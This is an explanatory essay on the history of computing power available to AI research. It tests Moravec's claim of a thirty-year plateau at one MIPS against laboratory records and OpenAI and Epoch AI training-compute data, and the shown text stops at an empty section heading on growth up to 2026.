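# The computing power available to AI research, from the 1950s to 2026

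## Moravec's account: thirty years at one million instructions per second

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed that the computing power available to artificial intelligence (AI) programs barely moved from one million instructions per second between 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. If he is right, the slow progress of those decades is poor evidence about how hard AI is, since almost nobody had tried it on an adequate machine. Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI systems, repeated the one-million figure and Moravec's explanation of it in *Reflections on 2025* (2025).

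Instructions are the elementary steps of a program, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory, and MIPS measures how many millions of them a machine executes per second. The measure is rough because one machine may need three instructions for what another does in one. To make speeds easier to compare, manufacturers in the 1980s measured their products against a minicomputer, Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX-11/780, which counted as 1 MIPS. MIPS Computer Systems, a workstation maker, was still quoting speeds in "vax-mips" in 1988. Learning systems spend most of their time on arithmetic with fractional numbers, so people who study them usually count floating-point operations instead. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of such numbers, and FLOP/s measures speed as the number of these operations per second.

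A machine's speed is different from the total work it does in a run. A 1-MIPS machine that runs for a day executes 1,000,000 × 86,400 instructions, or about 8.6 × 10^10, and it does more work if it runs longer. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer at Argonne National Laboratory and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The run took roughly 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, which a 1-MIPS machine could have executed in a little under five years. Moravec tracked the speed of the machine that one AI program could use. The company OpenAI and the research group Epoch later counted the operations in whole training runs, so his measure could stay flat while theirs rose.

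Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, although people often use it as if it described speed. According to the website *Computer History*, Gordon Moore's 1965 data were about the number of transistors per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Moravec relied on his own record of computing power, which doubled every two years from the Second World War until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s. Ten doublings from 1960 to 1980 and nearly seven more by 1990 give an increase of about 100,000 times, the figure in the claim.

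### The machines and the money

The evidence for the flat line is a list of the computers that AI laboratories typically used.

| Period | Machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a 1998 supercomputer | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | Digital PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | Digital PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
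| Late 1970s | Digital KL-10, at Stanford | A gift | 1.5 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Digital VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec attributed the pattern to changes in funding. In the 1950s governments hoped for quick results, such as the automatic translation of Russian scientific papers, and the few AI centres had the largest computers. The first programs disappointed, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States kept funding AI as insurance against another surprise, with enough money to buy medium-sized machines. Military support for research then fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. Laboratories had only small grants through the 1970s and kept their PDP-10s for almost the whole decade. Stanford got its faster KL-10 only because it had contributed to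 the design and Digital gave it one. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more research groups had to share it.

A machine's speed equals the dollars spent on it times the MIPS that each dollar buys. In AI, spending per machine fell about as fast as MIPS per dollar rose. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a chapter summary for his book *Robot*, gives prices of $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. With the $1,000 computer of 1990 included, the price of roughly 1 MIPS fell by a factor of 10,000. This is less than 100,000, but starting from the earliest machines closes most of the gap, because they were slower than 1 MIPS and the IBM 704 cost more than $10 million in 1998 terms.

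Moravec (1998) gives no series for total spending on AI hardware and no count of the researchers who shared it. *The big freeze*, the caption to the chart in his book, names both shrinking funds and growing numbers of machines as causes of the freeze, but his figures don't show how much each contributed. Time-sharing also complicates his list of machines. A program on a PDP-10 got only part of the machine's 1 MIPS on a busy afternoon, whereas the owner of a Sun-3 had the whole machine. Each researcher's share must therefore have risen in the 1980s, even where the machine's speed did not.

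By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer was so cheap that there was no reason to spend less, and further gains in hardware gave AI programs more computing power. Moravec's figures are 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. He described this as doubling every year, but doubling yearly from 1 MIPS in 1990 would give only 16 and 256. *Power and Presence* has somewhat lower figures, 30 MIPS in 1995 and just over 100 in 1997. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of the chart, has 1,000 MIPS in 2000, almost exactly ten doublings in ten years. The versions differ by about a year, too little to cast doubt on the rise after 1990.

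A few applications had more computing power than the rest of AI research, and computer chess is the one with a public record. Chess brought its sponsors good publicity, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel lent it their best machines from 1960 onwards. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. For any other task Deep Blue offered about a thousand MIPS, so the chess points on his chart are not quite comparable with the points for ordinary AI programs. He also named oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where the returns justified the largest computers, but this work was secret and he gave no figures for it. In *Power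 and Presence* he wrote only that such exceptions "probably exist".

### Whose machine, and was speed the shortage?

The journal that published Moravec's paper also published an exchange between him and the economist Robin Hanson. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the median researcher's, he argued, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it was the best computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec should have given figures for the best machines between 1960 and 1990 instead of the typical workstation. Hanson thought that AI researchers had been using the Connection Machine, a computer made of thousands of small processors, before 1990.

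Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer, and that everything it had spent on computers over the decades would not have bought one. (This is hard to reconcile with the $10 million "supercomputers" in his own price ladder.) He had also tried the Connection Machine. Several laboratories had received a version called the CM-2 with 4,096 processors, and during a 1992 sabbatical at Thinking Machines, its maker, he tried half a dozen ways to fit a robot-mapping program onto it. The program had to repeatedly align two grids of data, and communication between the processors was slow, so he never got more than about 40 usable MIPS. The workstation on his desk gave him 20, so two workstations would have done as well for far less money. According to Moravec, other users had the same experience.

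This is a good reason for not buying a CM-2 in 1992, but a weaker answer to Hanson, who had asked about the years before 1990. The CM-2 went on sale in 1987, when the usual workstation ran at 1 MIPS by Moravec's own figures, so 40 usable MIPS would have been a fortyfold advantage. Moravec's test also used a program that suited the machine badly, and he conceded that the CM-2 was very good at calculations that map neatly onto a grid.

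On the proposal to fire researchers, Moravec worked out a model. Suppose that AI needs a machine of 100 million MIPS, that a $100,000 computer gives 100 MIPS in the first year, and that the cost of computing halves annually. A thousand researchers with one such computer each must wait until year 20. Now keep the hardware budget fixed and share it among fewer people. Dividing the staff by some factor multiplies each survivor's power by the same factor, but saves only as many years as there are doublings in it:

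years to wait ≈ log₂(1,000 × number of researchers)

Five hundred researchers get a sufficient machine in year 19, 125 in year 17, and ten in about year 14. A hundredfold concentration therefore shortens the wait by six or seven years, but ten people must make in fourteen years all the discoveries that a thousand would have made in twenty. Moravec thought this hopeless, because research proceeds by trial and error and needs many people making many attempts. His answer is sensible, but it implies that if the number of attempts matters as much as the speed of the machine, the growth in the number of researchers that held AI at 1 MIPS also contributed to progress, and the thirty years were not simply lost. Hanson noted that the model was unfinished without an estimate of how many trials AI needs and how the rate of successful ones depends on people and machines, and nobody in the exchange had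 such an estimate.

Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples of progress that followed hardware, such as chess, vision, and speech and handwriting recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed limited them. Those researchers had chosen problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster machines would not have helped them much. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but repeated his view that computing set the pace under existing conditions. He pointed to mobile robots, which could not reliably cross a room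 in the 1980s and were driving across the country a decade later. This example is persuasive for robots, but it does not address the expert systems and common-sense databases that Hanson had in mind.

### McCarthy's contrary view

Moravec told Hanson that AI researchers had small computers partly because some leaders of the field did not want bigger ones. He meant mainly John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's doctoral adviser at Stanford. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy's position as the orthodoxy of the 1970s. McCarthy held that existing computers were sufficient and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

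Moravec wrote an early version of his argument, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, in May 1976. He compared the PDP-10 with animal nervous systems, found that it fell short by a factor of about a million, and blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress. McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, is dated later that month. He doubted that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought the computers of the time could achieve it if programmed well enough. But he also allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted.

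McCarthy's most interesting comment concerns the difference between speed and total work. Moravec had estimated that a PDP-10 took about 160 seconds to perform one simple operation, such as sharpening edges, on a picture of a million points, and that the human visual system applies about a thousand such operations to each image. McCarthy multiplied these figures and found that a PDP-10 could process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could demonstrate it on a single picture and leave the problem of speed to others.

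This argument is hard to fault on what a slow machine can compute, but it leaves out how anyone finds the right program. A researcher who must wait two days for each result can run fewer than two hundred trials in a year. Moravec had already argued in his essay that more computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment instead of reasoning about which would work. In 1998 he gave an example from robot vision. Programs that found three-dimensional objects in clutter took about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine, and there was no data for anything much more elaborate because, he wrote, "research careers are too short".

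McCarthy still held in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If a computer needed a great deal of calculation to match a person, he took this as a sign that its programmers did not understand the task, and he regarded chess machines as the main example. Moravec had already answered such arguments in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). He found the view that hardware suffices plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. Nobody has yet written a human-level program for a PDP-10, which is to be expected whether McCarthy was wrong or he was right but the program is very hard to find. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a machine may be fast enough to run a program but far too slow for discovering it.

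### Independent records of laboratory machines

Moravec compiled the 1-MIPS line himself, mostly from machines he knew first-hand, so it needs checking against other people's records, and its figures are approximate. Commenting on the 1998 paper, Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS ratings depend heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design. Moravec answered that his ratings of recent machines usually agreed to within a factor of two. His ratings of older machines look less certain. In comments from 1976, McCarthy assumed that a KL-10 was five times as fast as the original PDP-10, but Moravec lists the KL-10 at 1.5 MIPS and the original PDP-10 at just under 1. If McCarthy's ratio and Moravec's KL-10 figure are both right, the original PDP-10 ran at about 0.3 MIPS and the "flat" line rose fivefold at Stanford in the 1970s, which is still nearly flat compared with general growth of 100,000-fold.

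The fullest record from the 1970s concerns speech. In 1971 a group of scientists recommended a five-year programme, later sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of a thousand words. The systems were to run on a 100-MIPS machine and take a few times as long as the speaker did. Reddy, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon effort, put this at about 300 million instructions for each second of speech in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. The planners were assuming a computer a hundred times faster than the PDP-10s on which Carnegie Mellon's systems ran. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, compares the results of 1976. Harpy, the most successful system, needed 28 million instructions for each second of speech, and HWIM needed 500 million. At 1 MIPS, each second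 of speech would take Harpy about half a minute to process and HWIM more than eight minutes.

The speech programme confirms Moravec's account of the hardware, but the record is more mixed on what follows from it. Harpy met the programme's goals with a tenth of the computation that the planners had allowed, because it was well designed. Its builders compiled all its knowledge of words and grammar into one network in advance, and the program dropped every path through the network that fell too far behind the best. McCarthy could have claimed this as a victory for understanding over brute force. But Moravec's mechanism was also at work within the programme. Erman and colleagues observed that Harpy was easier to test because it took little computation to run, so its builders debugged and tuned it far more than the builders of the rival systems did theirs.

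Carnegie Mellon also built the first laboratory machine clearly above the line. C.mmp joined sixteen small PDP-11 processors to a shared memory, and Mashburn, in *The C.mmp/Hydra Project*, lists its performance as 3.0 MIPS in the configuration then running and 4.3 MIPS in a fuller one. It was hard to get programs to use all of that capacity. Oleinick (1978), in *The Implementation and Evaluation of Parallel Algorithms on C.mmp*, rewrote Harpy as eight cooperating processes and, after three rounds of improvement, got it to run 30 per cent faster than on a single KL-10. By Moravec's rating of the KL-10, that speed is equivalent to about 2 MIPS. Reddy reports that a version of Harpy on C.mmp recognised speech faster than it was spoken on several tasks. At 3 or 4 MIPS, these cannot have included the full thousand-word task. Researchers at the university certainly felt the shortage of computing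 power. Kriz, Reddy and colleagues (1978), in *Harp*, set out the design of a cheap 25-MIPS processor specifically for machine perception.

Lisp machines, single-user computers designed to run AI's main programming language, are a less obvious case. They sold at first for about $150,000, according to *The Lisp Machine*. In February 1984 Darrel VanBuer offered a rough ranking of them in *Lisp Machines*, an online discussion that Dyer began, but warned that no reasonable benchmark existed for such different systems. He put the Symbolics 3600 and the LMI Lambda level with a KL-10, at two to three times the speed of a VAX running a common version of Lisp, and the Xerox Dorado at five to ten times. Yet he ranked a VAX running ordinary Fortran or C above all of them. Lisp machines therefore seem to have been faster mainly because they lost less speed to the overheads of Lisp, not because they were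 faster than a 1-MIPS computer overall. In practice, their owners could run Lisp several times faster, and they gained further computing time because they didn't have to share the machine.

In the second half of the 1980s the best machines rose permanently above one MIPS. DARPA had begun a large programme called Strategic Computing in 1983, which paid for parallel computers as well as AI applications. With its support Carnegie Mellon built Warp, a row of ten processors that each performed up to 10 million floating-point operations per second. Warp was running by 1987, and the university's researchers used it for vision in their self-driving vehicles. Its peak of 100 million FLOP/s does not convert directly into MIPS, and few programs came near that peak, but even a tenth of it would have been several times what a Sun-3 could do. Ordinary computers were also getting faster, and by 1988 MIPS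 Computer Systems was selling a "12-vax-mips" machine that needed no special programming.

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon throughout this period, told Hanson that special-purpose vision computers always took about five years to become usable, and that by then the same power cost less in a general-purpose machine. That may explain why Warp and the Connection Machine did little for most AI researchers, whose workstations stayed near 1 MIPS until about 1990. But faster machines were available, and a well-funded vision group could get well beyond 1 MIPS some three years earlier than his chart shows.

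## Measurements of training compute, and what they show about 1960 to 1990

OpenAI and Epoch AI estimated the training compute of learning systems, which are programs that adjust their own numerical settings by working through examples. Only learning systems have training runs, and training compute is the number of operations in the run that produced the finished system. It omits earlier trials and abandoned designs because researchers rarely report them, as Epoch AI noted in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022).

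### Two ways to estimate training compute

Most of the systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The network first computes an answer to an example, and each connection then costs one multiplication and one addition. The training program next works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again. For a simple network this gives

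training compute ≈ 2 × 3 × connections × examples × passes through the examples

In *Estimation*, its guide to the method, Epoch AI prefers this count when a paper gives enough detail. Otherwise, researchers multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the program achieved. Papers seldom state the utilisation, so researchers usually have to guess it.

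OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, works out one system both ways. AlexNet is an image classifier that researchers at the University of Toronto trained in 2012 on two graphics chips, in five to six days. The two calculations are:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

2 chips × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

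OpenAI expressed its results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Its figures for AlexNet are 0.0054 by counting and 0.0058 by timing. (The first product above comes to 0.0056, presumably because the published inputs are rounded.)

The agreement is closer than the method can guarantee. The timing estimate assumes a utilisation of 33 per cent. Epoch AI often assumed 10 per cent in its 2022 study, and using that figure would cut the result to less than a third. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a quantity that grew several hundred thousandfold.

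### OpenAI's two trends

Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of about 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Training compute rose by a factor of more than 300,000, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, it would have increased only sevenfold.

*AI and Compute* covers well-known results that used a lot of computation for their time. Its appendix lists important work that used far less, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training that paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. The trend therefore describes the projects that used the most computation each year. Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019) that it implies little about future progress if progress depends on the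 computing power that talented researchers typically have. Hanson had raised much the same issue with Moravec, asking whose computer was supposed to count. Moravec's series follows the usual laboratory machine, so it would differ from the one in *AI and Compute* even if both measured the same quantity.

In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the analysis back to 1959 with ten older systems. They found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. They attributed the slower growth in this period to limits on computing power and on how much researchers were willing to spend on larger experiments. They thought the "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm and funding collapsed, had only a small effect on training compute.

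This seems to contradict Moravec, who blamed the loss of funding for three stagnant decades. Yet in a footnote OpenAI recommended the section of his 1998 paper that makes this argument, calling it a "vivid account" of the period. Both accounts can be true, since the total computation used in training can rise while computer speed stays flat. But the chart is also poor evidence about the AI winters, because it has no systems between its first, the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959, and its second, NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English. The line between them would look the same whether training compute had grown steadily or had stood still and then jumped, so the chart cannot show what the funding cuts of the 1970s did.

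The fast trend did not last either. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. Continuing the trend would have required training a system with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at an estimated cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

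### Epoch's three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) presented a much larger dataset of 123 "milestone" systems, which Epoch now calls notable models. A system qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, made a major advance on earlier results or was used in an important product. The choice was more subjective for systems from 2020 onwards because they had little time to collect citations.

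They divided the history into three eras. The first ends around 2010, when deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, began to spread. The other two overlap, because the researchers thought that a separate group of very large systems had appeared in late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo. Their main results were:

| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
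|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The change of pace around 2010 is very clear, since the first two intervals are far apart and starting the second era in 2012 instead makes almost no difference. The large-scale era is more doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large systems by eye and then found a statistical threshold that selected them. Systems chosen for their size will lie above the trend of the other systems. Lower thresholds gave doubling times of 10 to 12 months for the large systems, so the slower growth does not depend much on the threshold, but Sevilla and colleagues were still "not confident" in the distinction.

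The new study found a doubling time of 5.7 months, compared with OpenAI's 3.4. The difference is due more to the dates covered than to Epoch AI's larger dataset, which the organization mentioned when it announced the slower rate. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, from September 2012 to December 2017, they had 31 systems to OpenAI's 15 and found a similar doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2.

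OpenAI's period happens to begin with a university project on two graphics chips and end with some of the most expensive systems DeepMind had trained. Leaving out the large systems lengthens the doubling time over the same years to 4.5 months. The line fitted to the years after 2017 also starts at about a twentieth of the level where the earlier line ends, as one would expect if a few very large systems had made the earlier line steeper. Sevilla and colleagues allowed that a single trend might instead have slowed after 2017. They preferred two trends because this also accounts for the stall that Lyzhov found, and because companies had suddenly begun to spend much more on their leading projects. On either reading, OpenAI measured the growth in its own period about correctly, and the error was to expect the same rate afterwards.

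### No new record between 1960 and 1987

The doubling time of 21.3 months before 2010 is the figure relevant to Moravec's argument. It rests on 19 systems in 58 years, and an average over so long a period can hide decades without growth. To allow for errors, Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each estimate by a random number between a half and two. That range is too narrow for the oldest systems, for which OpenAI claimed accuracy only to an order of magnitude.

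Epoch AI has since added many early systems, and its table now has 23 estimates for the years before 1990. Its estimates are 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP for the perceptron of 1960 and 6.7 × 10^8 for the 1986 work that popularized back-propagation. If training compute had doubled every 21.3 months from the perceptron's level, it would have risen roughly 30,000-fold by late 1986. No estimate exceeds the perceptron's until NETtalk in June 1987, which used 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP, about 39 times as much.

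This plateau is only an interpretation of the table, and Sevilla and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. But it does not depend on the perceptron alone. Epoch AI gives 6.0 × 10^8 for Pandemonium, a 1959 program that learned to read Morse code, and 4.3 × 10^8 for Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the same year. Apart from the perceptron's, no later estimate exceeds either figure until back-propagation. Even if all three early figures were ten times too high, the increase by 1986 would be about tenfold, far less than 30,000-fold.

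The published trend and the plateau are compatible because average training compute could rise as the smallest systems grew, while the largest runs stayed the same size. The line fitted in 2022 starts at 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 and is still below 10^6 in 1960, so the perceptron lies about a thousand times above it. Back-propagation lies some 36 times below the line in 1986, and NETtalk is almost exactly on it.

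But the average barely rose either in these years. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the table's 13 estimates from 1959 to October 1986 gives a doubling time of about six years. Much of that growth comes from including ADALINE, a very small network from 1960 that used 6,600 FLOP. Without it, the doubling time is about 13 years. Extending the line to the end of 1989 shortens the doubling time to about three years, because several much larger systems appeared after 1986. That is still slower than Moore's law, but it is not close to flat. The estimates therefore support a plateau up to 1986, but provide only weak evidence of one across the full thirty years.

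The table also has large gaps. Of the 20 systems dated between the perceptron and NETtalk, ten have no estimate, and no system between late 1966 and September 1975 has one. Adding one large training run from those years could make the plateau disappear. Epoch AI attributes the missing figures to a lack of public information. Its least certain estimates may be too high or too low by a factor of 30.

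### How long the runs would take at 1 MIPS

Training compute is a total, so comparing it with Moravec's line requires a running time. If a 1-MIPS machine performed one FLOP with each instruction, the runs in the table would last as follows:

| System | Year | Training compute | Time at one million FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1960 | 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP | 12 minutes |
| Neocognitron, an image-recognition network | 1980 | 2.7 × 10^8 FLOP | 4.5 minutes |
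| Back-propagation | 1986 | 6.7 × 10^8 FLOP | 11 minutes |
| NETtalk | 1987 | 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP | 8 hours |
| Zip-code network | 1989 | 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP | 17 days |

Real machines of the period took longer, because a program must also fetch each number from memory and store the result, and one floating-point multiplication could take as long as several simple instructions. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) reports that a NETtalk network with 10,000 weights learned from about two letters per second on a VAX-11/780 with extra hardware for floating-point arithmetic. At 6 FLOP per weight for each letter, this is 120,000 FLOP/s. The VAX-11/780 is the machine that defines 1 MIPS, so each FLOP took as long as about eight instructions.

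At that speed, the 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP in Epoch's table would take 2.7 days instead of eight hours, which fits Sejnowski and Rosenberg's statement that they could train such a network "in a few days". The total also matches their description of the training. Their standard network had 18,629 weights, and they trained it with 50 passes through 1,024 words of children's speech. At about five letters per word, that is about 250,000 letters and almost exactly 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP.

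NETtalk thus broke a 27-year-old record on a machine no faster than the ones Moravec described, because its makers were willing to let the computer run for days. A VAX running their program for a month would have performed about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, more than 400 times the total for back-propagation a year earlier. So machine speed alone cannot explain why training runs had stayed below 10^9 FLOP. Researchers often shared their computers and needed many trials for each final run, which would have made long runs hard to justify. They may also have had little use for long runs, since small problems need little training. Some of the early applications that Sejnowski and Rosenberg mentioned were small abstract problems, although others were harder, such as forming the past tense of English verbs.

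Researchers did run short of computing power when they tried harder problems. Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave NETtalk only seven letters of text at a time, partly because their computing resources limited them to small networks. When they widened the window to eleven letters, its accuracy on the thousand most common English words rose from 95 to 97.5 per cent. This is direct evidence for Moravec's view that slow machines held learning back, although it comes from the end of the period he described.

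The zip-code network, which Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories built to read handwritten digits, fits less well. They trained it for three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. To perform 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP in that time, the workstation would have had to sustain almost six million FLOP/s, nearly fifty times the speed of the VAX on NETtalk. The network had about 64,000 connections, and training took 23 passes through 7,291 images. Counting operations therefore gives

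6 × 64,000 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP

This is 23 times lower than the figure in the table. LeCun's training method needed some extra arithmetic, but hardly that much, and Epoch AI gives only 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP for another AT&T digit reader of the same period. The table's figure is probably too high. At one million FLOP/s, the run would have lasted about 18 hours on the lower count, compared with 17 days on the table's figure. The lower count also implies that the workstation performed about 250,000 FLOP/s, twice the speed of the VAX. If the lower count is right, training compute still grew at the end of the 1980s, but by less than the table indicates, and runs of several days on fairly ordinary machines can account for the growth.

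These figures leave out most of the AI research that Moravec was writing about. OpenAI excluded expert systems, which attracted much of the period's investment, because people wrote their rules by hand and there was no training run to count. The same is true of theorem provers, most chess programs and the speech systems of the 1970s. These programs did their computing when someone used them, and could need a great deal of it. Harpy executed 28 million instructions for each second of speech, so half a minute of speech took more instructions than there were operations in the whole training run for back-propagation ten years later. For symbolic AI, the only available measure is the speed of the machine, and the main evidence is still Moravec's list and the laboratories' own records.

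## What changed after 1990

The hardware-based estimate of training compute also separates the causes of its growth:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × length of the run

All four factors have grown since 1990, and most of the growth came from higher spending. Spending per machine stopped falling in the 1990s after a long decline, and a few companies began to raise it steeply in the 2010s.

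### From cheaper machines to larger budgets

After 1990, a researcher who kept spending the same amount got a faster machine each time. In Epoch AI's table, AT&T's digit reader of 1989 took 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to train, and an image classifier that New York University trained on a single processor in 2006 took 7.5 × 10^14. Between the two, training compute doubled about every 16 months, close to the 18 months that Moravec gave for computers in the 1980s. This rate is only a rough guide, because the table's entries are widely scattered and other pairs would give different rates.

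The largest training runs grew much more slowly than computer speed in the 1990s. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM trained in 1992, used 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP, and the table has no estimate twice as high until November 2000. By Moravec's figures, computers became about 30 times faster between 1994 and 2000 alone. Researchers seem to have used much of this gain to shorten their runs, although many systems of the period have no estimate.

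Graphics processing units (GPUs) brought the next jump in speed per chip. A GPU draws images by applying the same arithmetic to many points at once, which also suits neural networks because they multiply and add large tables of numbers. The Connection Machine had offered similar parallelism in the 1980s, but it was expensive and had few buyers, whereas people bought GPUs in large numbers to play video games. Stanford researchers trained networks on GPUs in 2009, and the Swiss institute IDSIA was using four at a time by 2011. That year the University of Toronto trained a network with 3.7 × 10^16 FLOP on one chip, about 50 times as much as the New York run had used five years earlier. Longer training may account for part of the difference.

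To train one network on many chips, researchers usually give each chip a different share of the examples. Each chip calculates changes to the weights, and the chips combine their results before the next step. If the network is too big for one chip's memory, researchers also divide the weights among the chips. This communication takes time, which was also Moravec's difficulty with the Connection Machine. The number of chips still rose quickly, from four for a leading image classifier in 2014 to 800 for a Google project in 2016 and 5,064 for DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero in 2017. The work in the last two projects was unusually easy to divide, because Google was training many small networks separately and AlphaZero used nearly all its chips to play practice games against itself.

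In 2007, Google built a language model on 1,500 processors, using 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about three times what AlexNet needed five years later. The model counted sequences of words and was not a neural network, but it shows that at least one company already had much more computing power than anyone was using for neural networks.

Companies began to use that power for neural networks in late 2015. DeepMind's first AlphaGo, from October 2015, took 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, 38 times as much as Microsoft's ResNet-152, the best-known image classifier of that December. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that experiments from 2010 to 2018 had been small compared with the computing power available, so developers could grow their runs very fast until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, when they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI was "not confident in this explanation", but Google's 2007 model fits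 it well.

### From AlexNet to Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 81 million times as much as AlexNet. Because the factors multiply, their contributions are easiest to compare as doublings. In the table below, "days at full speed" is how long each run would have taken if its chips had never been idle, so it combines run length with utilisation.

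| Factor | AlexNet, 2012 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 16,384 | 8,192 times | 13.0 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 626 times | 9.3 |
| Days at full speed | 1.7 | 27 | 16 times | 4.0 |
| Training compute | 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 81 million times | 26.3 |

More chips account for half of the doublings, faster chips for about a third, and training time and utilisation for the remaining 15 per cent. AlexNet trained for five to six days, which implies a utilisation of about 31 per cent. Llama's run would have taken 68 days at 40 per cent utilisation or 90 days at 30 per cent, so in either case nearly all of that 15 per cent comes from longer training. Part of the gain in chip speed comes from lower-precision arithmetic, because the H100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and AlexNet's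 chips used 32-bit numbers.

The length of training runs has mattered more in recent years. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips in large runs has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53 and chip speed by 1.41. Longer runs therefore account for about a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably lasted between 90 and 165 days.

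At $25,000 per H100, the price Epoch AI uses in its chip sales data, Llama's chips cost about $410 million. That is about forty times Moravec's price for a laboratory machine of the mid-1960s, so the leading projects have more than reversed the fall in spending. This compares an exceptional machine with typical ones, the ambiguity that Hanson complained about. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that the computing power used for training grows 5.2-fold a year, with spending contributing about three quarters of the growth.

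### Growth up to 2026

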